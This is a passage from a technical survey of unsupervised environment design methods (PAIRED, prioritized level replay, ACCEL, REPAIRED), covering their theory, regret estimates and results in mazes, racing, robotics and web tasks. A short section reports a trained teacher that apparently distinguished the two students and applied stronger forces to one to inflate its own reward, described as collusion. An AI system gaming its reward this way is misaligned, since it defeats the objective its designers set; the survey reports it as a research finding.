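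Together, the two theorems show that Theorem 2 makes a strong assumption about the antagonist. If the antagonist is a single policy that the protagonist can copy, the gap at equilibrium cannot be positive. If the teacher and antagonist also play a joint best response, the gap equals the protagonist's largest regret, so the protagonist would have to play every level perfectly. A student without a map generally can't do that, because some mazes look alike at the start but need different moves. The proof avoids this difficulty by letting the teacher and antagonist choose the level and the antagonist's policy together, so that each maze can be paired with a policy made for it. In training, the antagonist is one network with the same 5 by 5 view as the protagonist, and it isn't told which maze the teacher has built.

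Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that if the teacher and antagonist don't coordinate, the protagonist only has to become as good as the antagonist, and if the antagonist stops improving, the teacher can't train the protagonist further. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, at which small changes to either player's strategy bring almost no improvement.

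### Results in mazes

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a minimax adversary that used the same kind of teacher network but no antagonist. They also tested a version that drew teachers and students from populations of three each, as the closest available approximation to POET. They tuned PAIRED and the minimax adversary with the same search over settings, and trained each method five times with different random seeds.

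The first experiment tracked solved path length, the length of the shortest route through a maze that the student has completed. PAIRED's teacher began with short routes and few blocks and gradually increased both, and the protagonist solved longer and longer routes. Under minimax training, with or without populations, the solved routes stayed about as short as under domain randomization. The measure depends on the teacher as well as the student, because a student may be able to solve mazes with longer routes than its teacher ever proposes.

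The second experiment tested the students on mazes they had never seen. Two of the tests differed from training mainly in the number of blocks, and students from all three methods transferred well to them, although the minimax students were clearly worse with 50 blocks. A third test, Four Rooms, required little more than walking through gaps in a few walls. Jaques and Dennis show a student trained on random mazes failing to find the goal there because it has not learned to walk around walls.

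PAIRED had a large advantage in the three hardest tests, a grid of 16 rooms and two hand-designed mazes named Labyrinth and Maze. The success rates on the last two were:

| Test level | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each of the five trained students had ten attempts at each level, so PAIRED succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts on Labyrinth and 9 of 50 on Maze. Ten attempts by the same student are not independent evidence about a training method, and the minimax adversary's five successes on Labyrinth could all have come from one lucky training run. Jaques and Dennis later wrote that only PAIRED could occasionally solve these two levels, which is true of Maze but not of Labyrinth, given those five successes.

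Dennis and colleagues attribute PAIRED's advantage to the structure of its training mazes. Within the student's limited view, these mazes often looked like the corridors of a real maze, although the teacher had not been given a definition of one. Random placement very rarely produces such corridors. However, the solved path lengths came from an experiment in which the students trained on the ordinary reward, while the transfer results came from one in which they trained on regret with a different teacher network.

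PAIRED also trained slowly. Its 2020 students trained for 3 billion steps. A year later, Jiang and colleagues reported that students trained by replaying randomly generated mazes had significantly outperformed them well before 250 million steps.

### How the teacher writes down a maze

The results depended heavily on how the teacher specifies a maze. Besides the version that places one object at a time, Dennis and colleagues tried one in which the teacher scans all 169 tiles from top left to bottom right and places the start, the goal, a block or nothing on each. If it places the start or goal a second time, the object moves to the new tile. This version can produce more varied mazes because the number of blocks has no fixed limit. But its average solved path length was only about 2, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted.

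Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained teacher produces more impossible mazes when it scans. Both students fail these mazes, so the students cannot learn from them and the teacher gets no signal about how to improve. Training would then start close to the equilibrium in which everyone earns zero. They advise designers to ensure that a teacher acting at random can produce feasible levels.

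The scanning rule may be another cause. A teacher that chose among the four options with equal probability would keep moving the start and goal until almost the end of the scan. Both would usually end up in the bottom row, within a few tiles of each other, so the students would start by practising very short routes. Under either explanation, regret gives little guidance early in training, when the antagonist can solve only the levels that the teacher happens to make easy.

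### Replacing the fixed antagonist

If the protagonist ends up at least as good as the antagonist, a stronger antagonist should help. Dennis and colleagues worried that if the same student was always the antagonist, it could stop improving and limit how complex the mazes became. They tried two alternatives. Flexible PAIRED treats whichever of two students is currently doing better as the antagonist. The population version trains several students, each of which attempts every level once, and estimates regret as the best student's return minus the average return across all students. It also chooses the teacher at random from a population for each episode.

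Neither version built more complex mazes than PAIRED with a fixed antagonist, and both did worse in the transfer tests, though they could still solve some of the Labyrinth and Maze trials. Theorem 2 requires the teacher and antagonist to coordinate, and Dennis and colleagues think the changes prevented this because the teacher no longer had a fixed partner. This explanation fits the results, but they tested it only in mazes and called for experiments in other domains.

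Gur and colleagues found the opposite when they trained students to fill in forms on web pages. Their teacher assembled websites from 40 ready-made elements such as text boxes, menus and buttons, and the students had to enter the right information in the right places. The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting, whereas Flexible PAIRED improved considerably on it. They computed the flexible estimate as

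Regret = max(R_A, R_P) − ½(R_A + R_P)

where R_A and R_P are the two students' returns. This is half the absolute difference between them. If the students earn 0.2 and 0.6, the teacher receives 0.2 whichever student is ahead. With a fixed antagonist and one attempt each, it would receive 0.4 or −0.4 depending on which student had earned more.

Gur and colleagues attribute the original's failure to the small differences between students early in training, which gave the teacher little to learn from. The flexible estimate is half the difference between the students, so it is also small when they perform alike. Its advantage is that it is never negative, so the teacher gets a positive reward from any level where the students perform differently.

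Flexible PAIRED does not help when both students fail in the same way. Gur and colleagues describe a shopping site whose home page has many elements, only one of which leads to the user's account. Both students keep clicking on the wrong elements and earn about the same low return. The regret is therefore close to zero even though the task is possible, and the teacher has no reason to prefer an easier level. To address this, Gur and colleagues gave the teacher a second objective tied to the better student's return. The teacher learns to add elements when this return is positive and to simplify the site by leaving more places empty when it is negative.

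Adding this objective improved both the original and the flexible versions. The combined method, Flexible b-PAIRED, succeeded in more than 80% of attempts at the easiest versions of unseen tasks such as logging in or booking a flight. It also outperformed domain randomization and a curriculum that raised the difficulty on a fixed schedule. Students trained on the fixed schedule did better at first than those trained with Flexible PAIRED, but their performance dropped once the sites became too hard for them.

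### Forces on a simulated robot

Dennis and colleagues also tested PAIRED on a one-legged hopper, with the kind of physical disturbances that Pinto and colleagues had designed their adversary to apply. The teacher added a twisting force, or torque, to each joint at every time step. The students first trained for 100 iterations without disturbances. Over the next 300 iterations, the limit on the teacher's torques rose from a tenth of the hopper's strength to its full strength, and training then continued at that level.

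The minimax adversary at full strength held the student's reward at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher also lowered the reward, but it kept the task possible without anyone tuning its limits by hand. In later tests with different hopper mass and friction, students trained with PAIRED coped better than those trained with minimax. Dennis and colleagues did not tune the minimax adversary's limits, so we can infer little from the comparison about how well a carefully limited adversary, like the one Pinto and colleagues used, would have done.

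In this experiment the teacher observed only the time step, not the hopper's position or movement, and both students received identical torques. The regret estimate depends on the torques being identical, because if the teacher could disturb the protagonist more than the antagonist, the antagonist's success would not show that the protagonist's task was possible.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes a trial in which this apparently happened. Dennis and colleagues had let the teacher change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode. The teacher appeared to tell the two students apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap and so raised the teacher's reward, but training in this setting did not work.

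The researchers never fully established how the teacher told the students apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once the students had learned to move differently, the teacher may have been able to tell from the robot's state which of them was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the teacher could recognise.

Giving both students the same level prevents this kind of collusion, but the teacher can still choose levels that happen to suit the antagonist. In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED's teacher gradually shifted to simple tracks that suited the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones.

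## 2020 to 2022: Replaying high-regret levels instead of learning to build them

PAIRED's teacher learns from a weak signal, the gap between two students that are still learning. Prioritized level replay (PLR) needs neither a trained teacher nor an antagonist. It generates levels at random, estimates how much the student could still learn from each, and has the student replay those with the highest estimates. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced PLR in *Prioritized Level Replay* as a practical way to choose training levels, with no guarantee about regret. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues showed that PLR is a form of unsupervised environment design and proved a guarantee for a modified version.

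### A buffer, a score and a coin flip

PLR needs a random level generator and a way to return to any level it has produced. Many simulators offer both, because the same random seed always produces the same level. When the supply of levels is unlimited, PLR keeps a buffer of K high-scoring levels. Each episode has four steps:

1. PLR flips a weighted coin. With probability p it replays a level from the buffer, and otherwise it generates a new one.
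2. The student plays the level and learns from it.
3. PLR scores the level by comparing the student's returns with its predictions.
4. If the level is new and the buffer is full, PLR finds the stored level that it is least likely to replay. The new level takes its place if it has a higher score.

The choice of which level to replay depends on both score and staleness, the number of episodes since the student last played the level:

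P_replay = (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C

P_S favours levels with high scores, P_C is proportional to staleness, and ρ sets the balance between them. To compute P_S, PLR usually ranks the levels by score and gives the level in place r a weight of (1/r)^(1/β). The lower the temperature β, the more the top-ranked levels dominate. Here is an example with three levels, β = 1 and ρ = 0.3:

| Level | Rank by score | Episodes since last played | P_S | P_C | Chance of replay |
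|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| B | 2 | 40 | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| C | 3 | 50 | 18% | 50% | 28% |

Staleness matters because a level's score is updated only when the student plays it. A level that was far too hard a thousand updates ago may now be suitable but still have its old score. In the experiments of Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both scores and staleness.

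Buffer sizes and temperatures vary widely. Jiang and colleagues used a buffer of 4,000 mazes and a temperature of 0.3, which gives the top-ranked maze about 87% of P_S and the second about 9%. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) uses a buffer of 50,000 levels and a temperature of 1, so the top level gets less than 9%.

### Scoring levels by surprise

The original score uses the student's value network, the second network that predicts its returns. After each step, the student can compare its prediction with the reward it has just received plus its new prediction. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

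δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here V(s_t) is the predicted return from the situation at step t, and r_t and γ are again the reward and the discount factor. PLR combines the errors over an episode of T steps into a score called the L1 value loss:

Score = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k |

The inner sum estimates how much better or worse the rest of the episode went than the student had predicted at step t. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later errors receive. Because the formula takes absolute values, results better or worse than predicted both raise the score.

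Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected this score to pick out levels at the limit of the student's ability. The student's predictions become accurate on trivial levels and on levels far beyond its ability, so the errors there are small. They are largest on levels the student solves only some of the time. The researchers called this the value correction hypothesis and proposed it for tasks with sparse rewards, such as a maze that gives a reward only at the goal.

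PLR's main test was Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games that generate their own levels. The student trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, then played levels it had not seen. With uniform sampling's score set to 100, PLR scored 128. UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the student sees, scored 130 on its own and 176 combined with PLR.

PLR's gains were statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The average return rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but stayed at 5.5 in a maze game. Other scores based on prediction errors or on the student's uncertainty improved results in some games and worsened them in others.

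Each game had only 200 training levels, so Procgen did not test whether PLR could search a very large space. Grid-world experiments came closer to such a test, and in them PLR moved from easier levels to harder ones even though it was not given the levels' known difficulties. In the most difficult grid world, PLR took about 4,000 updates to find a useful order. Students trained with PLR on 6,000 levels then did better on unseen levels than students that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion available.

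### Why the generator cannot collapse

A trained teacher can settle on sealed mazes and then get no signal that would lead it back to solvable ones. A random generator doesn't learn, so it is as likely to produce a useful maze at the end of training as at the start. It may produce many sealed mazes in a row, but this only wastes time.

PLR can still choose badly from the levels the generator produces. The L1 value loss measures the student's prediction error, which stays high on levels that depend on luck even after the student has learned everything it can, so the buffer may fill with levels that teach nothing. *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (2021) also discusses this weakness. But new levels keep arriving, so a better score could start finding useful ones again without any change to the generator.

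### Two teachers in one game

Jiang and colleagues placed PAIRED and PLR in a common framework, which they called dual curriculum design. The student has two teachers: a generator that makes new levels and a curator that selects old ones for replay. Several methods differ only in how they fill these two roles.

| Method | Generator | Curator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random | None |
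| PAIRED | Trained to maximise estimated regret | None |
| PLR | Random | Replays levels with high scores |
| REPAIRED | Trained to maximise estimated regret | Replays levels with high estimated regret |

In the game they analysed, the first teacher chooses the level with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Each teacher has its own reward, and the student tries to maximise its reward on the mixture of levels. Theorem 1 shows that a Nash equilibrium of this game is also an approximate equilibrium of a simpler game with only one teacher, meaning that no player in the simpler game could gain more than a limited amount by changing its strategy alone.

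If B is the largest possible difference between the two teachers' rewards, the limit is 2B(1 − p) when only the first teacher remains and 2Bp when only the second does. For a single teacher that maximises the weighted average of both rewards, the limit is 2Bp(1 − p). If both teachers maximise regret, B is zero and the equilibrium is exact, so REPAIRED's student follows a minimax regret policy at that equilibrium.

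Corollary 1 applies the theorem to PLR. The first teacher is a curator that replays the levels with the highest regret, and the second generates levels at random. Let W be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, and R* the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. At equilibrium, the student's largest regret is at most

R* + 2W(1 − p)

The printed corollary has the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof supports this bound. The argument has four steps:

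1. At equilibrium, no other policy earns more on the mixture of replayed and random levels.
2. Replacing the random levels with replayed ones changes any policy's average return by at most W(1 − p). This applies to both the student's policy and any rival, so no rival can beat the student by more than 2W(1 − p) on the replayed levels.
3. A minimax regret policy has a regret of at most R* on those levels, so the student's regret there is at most R* + 2W(1 − p).
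4. The curator replays only the levels on which the student's regret is largest, so the limit holds for all levels.

In the maze, returns lie between 0 and 1, so W is about 1. If half the episodes are replays, the limit is R* + 1, which is uninformative because regret never exceeds 1. At 95% replay the limit is R* + 0.1, and at 100% it is R*.

### Why robust PLR trains on less data

Training on random levels can move the student away from minimax regret because it favors policies that do moderately well on ordinary levels. Jiang and colleagues proved this with a constructed example. In the version below, two levels are special and thousands are ordinary.

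| Policy | Return on special level 1 | Return on special level 2 | Return on each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Generalist 1 | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Generalist 2 | 0 | 52 | 26 |

A student that picks one of the two specialist policies at random for each episode averages 50 on each special level. Its regret there is 50, the smallest worst-case regret possible. But if half the training episodes use random levels and the other half replay the two special levels, a specialist averages about 25 over all episodes and a generalist about 26, so the student switches to the generalists. Its average on each special level then falls to 26, and its regret rises to 74. If it trained only on the replayed levels, the specialists would average 50 and the generalists 26, so it would keep the specialists.

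Robust PLR, which Jiang and colleagues write as PLR⊥, removes this influence by updating the student's policy only on replayed levels. The student still plays new levels, but only so that the curator can score them. This makes p equal to 1 in Corollary 1, however often the coin flip produces a new level. With equal numbers of new and replayed levels, the student learns from half as much data as in ordinary PLR.

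The guarantee requires a curator that can compute the student's true regret and choose from every possible level. It doesn't rely on PAIRED's assumption that the teacher and antagonist play a joint best response, but its own requirements are just as hard to meet in practice, because a real curator has only a few thousand levels in its buffer and can only estimate the student's regret on them.

### Two ways to estimate regret

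The L1 value loss is a poor estimate of regret because it rises when the student does worse than predicted, even if no policy could have done better. Jiang and colleagues also warn that in the long run it can favour policies whose results vary a lot. They replaced it with one of two other scores.

The first, positive value loss, counts only the steps from which the student did better than it had predicted:

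Positive value loss = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 )

The reasoning is that if the student has just done better than its prediction, its usual performance must be below what is achievable. But the estimate depends heavily on the current policy, because it can only reveal improvements the student happens to make.

The second score, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the student's predictions with R_max, the highest return it has achieved on that level at any point in training:

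Maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) )

An early success still counts toward this score even if the student later gets worse. When rewards arrive throughout the episode, as in a driving game, Jiang and colleagues use only the prediction at the start, so the score is R_max − V(s_0).

In an example episode of three steps with γ = λ = 1, the student predicts returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Its best return so far on this level is 0.8, and the only reward comes at the end. If it succeeds again and earns 0.8, the return minus each prediction is 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. The L1 value loss is then (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3 = 0.30, the positive value loss is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.27, and the maximum Monte Carlo score is (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1)/3 = 0.23. The next table adds two other outcomes.

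| Outcome | L1 value loss | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student earns 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Student fails, having earned 0.8 before | 0.57 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Maze is sealed, so every attempt earns 0 | 0.57 | 0 | −0.57 |

The last row shows the advantage of the two newer scores. A student without a map may predict a high return in a sealed maze that looks like one it can solve. The actual return falls short of that prediction, so the maze gets a high L1 value loss, while the newer scores rank it at or near the bottom. They also give a low score to a solvable maze that the student has never finished.

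### Results in mazes

Jiang and colleagues tested these methods in mazes similar to those of Dennis and colleagues, but with up to 25 blocks and a student that could see 7 by 7 tiles. They trained ten students with each method for 250 million steps and tested them on eight kinds of unseen maze. The table gives mean test returns for three of these kinds and the average over all eight.

| Test | Domain randomization | Minimax adversary | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
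|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sixteen rooms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| All eight | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both versions of PLR beat PAIRED by a margin that was statistically significant at the 5% level. They also beat PAIRED's 2020 students, which had trained for 3 billion steps.

The evidence that robust PLR improves on ordinary PLR is weaker. Their averages of 0.6 and 0.5 each have a standard error of about 0.1. When robust PLR was trained for 500 million steps instead of 250 million, so that it made as many policy updates as PLR, its average rose to 0.7 and the difference became significant. The maze experiment therefore shows that replayed levels are better training data, but not that robust PLR needs less simulation. The evidence is stronger in a car-racing game, where robust PLR clearly beat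 PLR despite making half as many updates.

Robust PLR's students learned to follow an approximate right-hand rule, keeping a wall on their right as they moved. In a maze whose walls all connect, this rule leads them past every opening without a map. It also works in unfamiliar mazes, which may help explain the students' results on the test levels.

The mazes PLR selected for training also became more complex, although the generator never changed. Their shortest paths grew steadily longer, while those in random mazes stayed about the same length. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a student's regret may depend on only a few features of a maze, which would let random search find suitable mazes quickly. PLR also ran faster than PAIRED, taking about 100 hours for 250 million steps compared with 160, though domain randomization took only 40.

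The number of blocks strongly affected how PAIRED compared with domain randomization. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues gave PAIRED's teacher 50 blocks but their domain randomization baseline only 25. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50, domain randomization did better than PAIRED. After 500 million steps, domain randomization and all the replay methods succeeded on nearly every attempt at most of the test mazes. Part of PAIRED's original advantage may have come from the extra blocks. A curriculum adds little if random levels already contain enough structure.

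### Editing levels instead of starting again

PLR can find and keep a good maze, but it can't build on it because it generates every new maze from scratch. As the student improves, fewer random mazes are challenging enough to be useful. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a method called Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL).

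ACCEL adds a step to robust PLR's loop. After the student has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The student then plays the edited level without learning from it. If the positive value loss is high enough, ACCEL adds the edited level to the buffer and can edit it again later.

In mazes, this process can start from an empty room. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one family of mazes through 63 generations of edits and tested four saved versions of the student on them. All four could solve the maze from generation 27, but only the two most experienced versions earned high returns on the one from generation 63.

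The method assumes that similar levels usually have similar regret. Adding a single block can break this assumption by sealing off the goal. But the student can't do better than it predicted in a sealed maze, so the maze normally scores near zero and stays out of the buffer. The original maze can still be edited again. Failed edits waste some computation, but the editor isn't trained, so it doesn't learn to make more of them.

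ACCEL filters levels by estimated regret and trains one student for all of them, whereas POET used hand-chosen score thresholds and a separate walker for each course.

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained five students with each method in mazes for 20,000 policy updates, or about 350 million steps. The random generator could place up to 60 blocks. Averaged over 12 test mazes, ACCEL's students succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 71% for PLR and 62% for domain randomization. PAIRED reached 39% and the minimax adversary 5%. These two results came from the 2021 experiments, which used about 30,000 updates. ACCEL's advantage over PLR was significant at the 5% level and remained almost as large when ACCEL started from random mazes instead of empty rooms.

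The students, trained on mazes of 15 × 15 tiles, also attempted mazes of 51 × 51. ACCEL's students solved 53% and PLR's solved 25%, while the other methods' students failed. The successful students roughly followed a left-hand rule. At 101 × 101 tiles, ACCEL's students solved 7% or 8%, depending on how ACCEL had started, and PLR's solved 4%.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested whether ACCEL did better simply because editing gave it more levels to choose from. When they replaced the edits with the same number of extra random levels, average success after 10,000 updates fell from 79% to 58%. An editor trained to maximise positive value loss reached 74%. Random edits did at least as well as trained ones, much as random generation had done better than PAIRED's trained teacher.

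ACCEL had a larger advantage with the two-legged walker from POET's obstacle courses. After 30,000 updates, its students averaged a return of 203 over six test courses, compared with 103 for PLR and 61 for domain randomization. PAIRED and the minimax adversary averaged slightly below zero. On a standard difficult course, ACCEL's students earned 236, close to the 239 earned by a student trained on that course alone. ACCEL's average fell to 141 when it didn't start with easy courses. Many random courses are so hard that the walker learns to stand still, as beginners did on POET's hardest courses.

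The comparison with POET itself is less direct. ACCEL made courses that met POET's criteria for "extremely challenging", and its students solved 12% of unseen courses in this category, compared with 1% for PLR. They rarely solved courses built to the specifications of six that POET had solved, although nine of the ten students succeeded at least once. POET's walkers had practised one fixed layout, while ACCEL's students faced a new layout on each attempt. Parker-Holder and colleagues report in one passage that ACCEL used under 0.5% of POET's simulation steps, and in another under 0.05%. Either figure is a large saving, though ACCEL produces one fairly versatile walker instead of a group of specialists.

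### From mazes to billions of tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), describes the largest documented use of PLR. The student, AdA, learned in a simulated three-dimensional world where it had to combine objects according to rules that might be hidden. During training it had up to six trials at each task and could remember what it had learned in earlier trials. The main version trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, most of them probably too easy or too hard at any given time.

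The Adaptive Agents Team adapted robust PLR to this setting. It scored each task only on the final trial, after AdA had had time to work out the rules, and adjusted for differences in length between tasks. The team also tried a simpler filter. To judge whether AdA could learn from a task, the filter compared AdA's performance with that of a policy that did nothing, among other checks. Both methods did much better than uniform sampling, and PLR did best, especially when AdA had many trials. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method selected for complexity directly. The team ran each comparison only once, on the grounds that results varied little between runs.

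More recent methods often keep PLR's loop and change one part of it. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) chooses between random and replayed levels in the same way but also varies episode length. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses PLR's combination of score and staleness to choose levels from its buffer. *PACE* keeps the buffer and the random choice between new and replayed levels, but scores a level by how much a trial update on it changes the student's network.

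### What replay cannot guarantee

As with PAIRED, the guarantees hold only at an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues stress that training may never reach one. ACCEL has the same limitation because its guarantee comes from robust PLR. The good test results are therefore evidence that the methods work in these environments, but not that their students have reached a minimax regret policy.

Replay also depends entirely on the levels the generator supplies. Random search worked well in mazes and on racetracks, but Jiang and colleagues expect it to struggle when levels have many more adjustable features and useful combinations are rare. ACCEL reduces this problem by making small changes to levels that are already useful, but a few early levels can become the ancestors of much of its buffer. In a small test environment with pools of lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues found that a larger buffer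 and a steady supply of new random levels gave more variety and better results. They expect larger environments to need methods that actively encourage variety.

Starting with simple levels, as ACCEL does, isn't always possible either. An empty room is easy to describe and solve, but in hide-and-seek, a level that is easy for the players may need a more complicated design.

The designer still has to decide which features of a level can vary. If the generator can place only walls, a start and a goal, neither replay nor editing will produce a maze with locked doors, so the student gets no practice using keys.

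## 2021 to 2023: How PAIRED came to build trivial levels

PAIRED's teacher gets no reward for a sealed maze, but it can still build useless levels. In the 2021 car-racing experiments of Jiang and colleagues, it drifted towards simple tracks. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues studied how this happens and tested several fixes in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023). They also saw the teacher build nearly empty mazes, for a different reason.

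### Designing a race track

The student sees its car from above, in images of 96 by 96 pixels, and controls the steering, the accelerator and the brake. The teacher designs the track by choosing up to 12 points, one at a time, on a 10 by 10 grid. The game turns these points into a smooth closed loop, with fixed limits on how sharply the track can bend.

The track has L tiles. The student earns 1000/L points for each tile it reaches for the first time and loses 0.1 points at every time step. A full lap in 600 steps earns 1,000 − 60 = 940 points, while a student that reaches almost no tiles finishes below zero.

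This game lacks two of the maze's difficulties. A good driver should be able to complete any loop within the limits, so the teacher cannot build the equivalent of a sealed maze. The student also earns points all the way round the track, whereas a maze gives a reward only at the goal.

### How the protagonist fell behind

In Mediratta and colleagues' training curves, the protagonist's average return stays below the antagonist's throughout training and eventually levels off. After 2 million steps, the tracks became much less complex. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks. The antagonist drove these tracks easily, although both students trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm. Jiang and colleagues also found that the protagonist could no longer drive the original game's tracks, which are simpler than the Formula One circuits used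 in the final tests.

The problem began with early tracks that exposed the protagonist's weaknesses. The teacher's reward rises as much when the antagonist does better as when the protagonist does worse, which Dharna and colleagues describe as an incentive to help the antagonist succeed. Once the antagonist is slightly ahead on some kind of track, the teacher gets more reward by building that kind again, so the protagonist has to practise on tracks that suit the antagonist.

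An invented example shows why the tracks become simpler. Suppose that a perfect driver would earn 950 points on each of two tracks.

| Track | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 900 | 100 | 800 | 850 |
| Winding | 500 | 50 | 450 | 900 |

The protagonist's true regret is slightly higher on the winding track, but its estimated regret is much higher on the round one because the antagonist drives it almost perfectly. When the protagonist does badly everywhere, its return varies little between tracks, so the estimate mostly depends on the antagonist's return, which is highest on the simplest tracks.

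This protagonist fails on round tracks, so they are not strictly trivial for it. PAIRED should start with such levels and move on once the protagonist has mastered them. In the racing game, the protagonist never mastered the round tracks, so the teacher could keep earning a high reward from them. The antagonist had little left to learn there.

Mediratta and colleagues treat the protagonist's failure to recover as an exploration problem. It drove poorly, but it did not discover anything better by trying small variations. They don't identify which driving habits held it back. They conclude that the wrong sequence of early tasks can leave a student unable to learn anything. PAIRED's guarantees do not rule this out, because they hold only at an equilibrium, which this training clearly had not reached.

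### Adding replay to PAIRED

Jiang and colleagues had already tried to reduce the problem with REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED), which adds robust PLR's replay to PAIRED's trained teacher. The two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, each have a buffer of high-regret levels. In the racing game, about half the episodes are replays, in which each student trains on a track from its own buffer. In the rest, the teacher builds a new track and both students drive it without learning from it. The gap between their returns is the teacher's reward, and the track can enter their buffers if it scores highly enough.

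The teacher's latest tracks therefore have less influence on what the students practise. If the teacher has switched to round tracks, the buffers may still hold earlier, more demanding ones. REPAIRED recovered much of the tracks' complexity.

For the final test, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 Formula One circuits, each too intricate to describe with 12 points. They trained ten students with each method for 5 million steps, and each student attempted every circuit ten times.

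| Method | Mean return over 20 circuits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 534 | 7 |
| PLR | 408 | 12 |
| Domain randomization | 341 | 22 |
| REPAIRED | 293 | 18 |
| PAIRED | 19 | 15 |

PAIRED's average was below zero on nine of the 20 circuits. REPAIRED's advantage over PAIRED was significant at the 0.1% level, as was robust PLR's advantage over every other method. Training on random tracks gave a higher average than REPAIRED on 19 of the circuits. But the same students drove every circuit, so these results are not independent, and the overall difference of 48 points is only about 1.7 times its standard error. This is therefore weak evidence that REPAIRED is worse than training on random tracks.

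Comparing REPAIRED with robust PLR gives stronger evidence against the trained teacher. Both methods use replay, but robust PLR gets its new tracks from a random generator, and robust PLR scored 241 points higher. The two methods also used different regret scores, so the teacher may not explain the whole gap. In mazes with up to 25 blocks, REPAIRED averaged a test return of 0.4, twice PAIRED's but no more than domain randomization's.

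Training on random tracks is a strong baseline in this game. Jiang and colleagues explain that frequent rewards make driving easier to learn, and that random tracks occasionally include hairpin bends like those on real circuits. Robust PLR's students also beat AttentionAgent, the best earlier system for the game, which averaged 477 after 8.2 billion steps of training. Only one trained copy of AttentionAgent was available, so another training run could have produced a different average.

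### Why the teacher is hard to train

The teacher receives a single reward, after it finishes a level. Mediratta and colleagues count more than 169 parameters in a maze, because each of the 169 tiles may hold a block and the start and goal also need positions. In the version with 25 blocks, the teacher makes 27 placements before either student moves. If the ninth block seals off the goal, the teacher gets zero reward for the whole maze and no information about which block caused it.

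The reward for a level also keeps changing because both students are learning. In the 25-block mazes, Jiang and colleagues saw the teacher's reward fall as the protagonist adapted to its designs, then rise again when the teacher found new designs on which the students performed differently. The teacher responds slowly because its network changes only through small updates, whereas a replay buffer can switch to a different level immediately. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) still lists the changing students and the teacher's single, delayed reward among PAIRED's drawbacks.

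A teacher trained in this way may also settle on a few designs too early. Researchers measure how varied its choices are by the entropy of its policy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible choice. A teacher that is equally likely to choose any of 169 tiles has an entropy of log 169, or about 5.1, and one that always chooses the same tile has an entropy of 0. Reinforcement learning makes choices that have paid off more probable, so entropy normally falls during training. If it falls too soon, the teacher almost never tries the alternatives and cannot discover that they would earn more. This is called entropy collapse.

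When the teacher always had 25 blocks to place, its entropy dropped sharply and so did the number of blocks in the finished mazes, many of which ended up empty. The mazes could become sparse only if the teacher kept choosing tiles it had already filled. Mediratta and colleagues found the same trend when the number of blocks varied between 0 and 60.

The sparse mazes were trivial for both students, unlike the round race tracks, which the protagonist kept failing. The students did about equally well in the mazes, so the teacher got hardly any reward for building them, but by then it seldom built other levels that might have brought a higher reward.

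### A difficulty budget for websites

The second objective that Gur and colleagues gave their web-form teacher in 2021, for cases where both students fail alike, works as a budget for page elements. At each design step, the teacher can add an element or skip the step, and it minimises

Budget loss = R × Σ log π(skip)

where R is the better student's return, π(skip) is the probability of skipping, and the sum runs over all the design steps.

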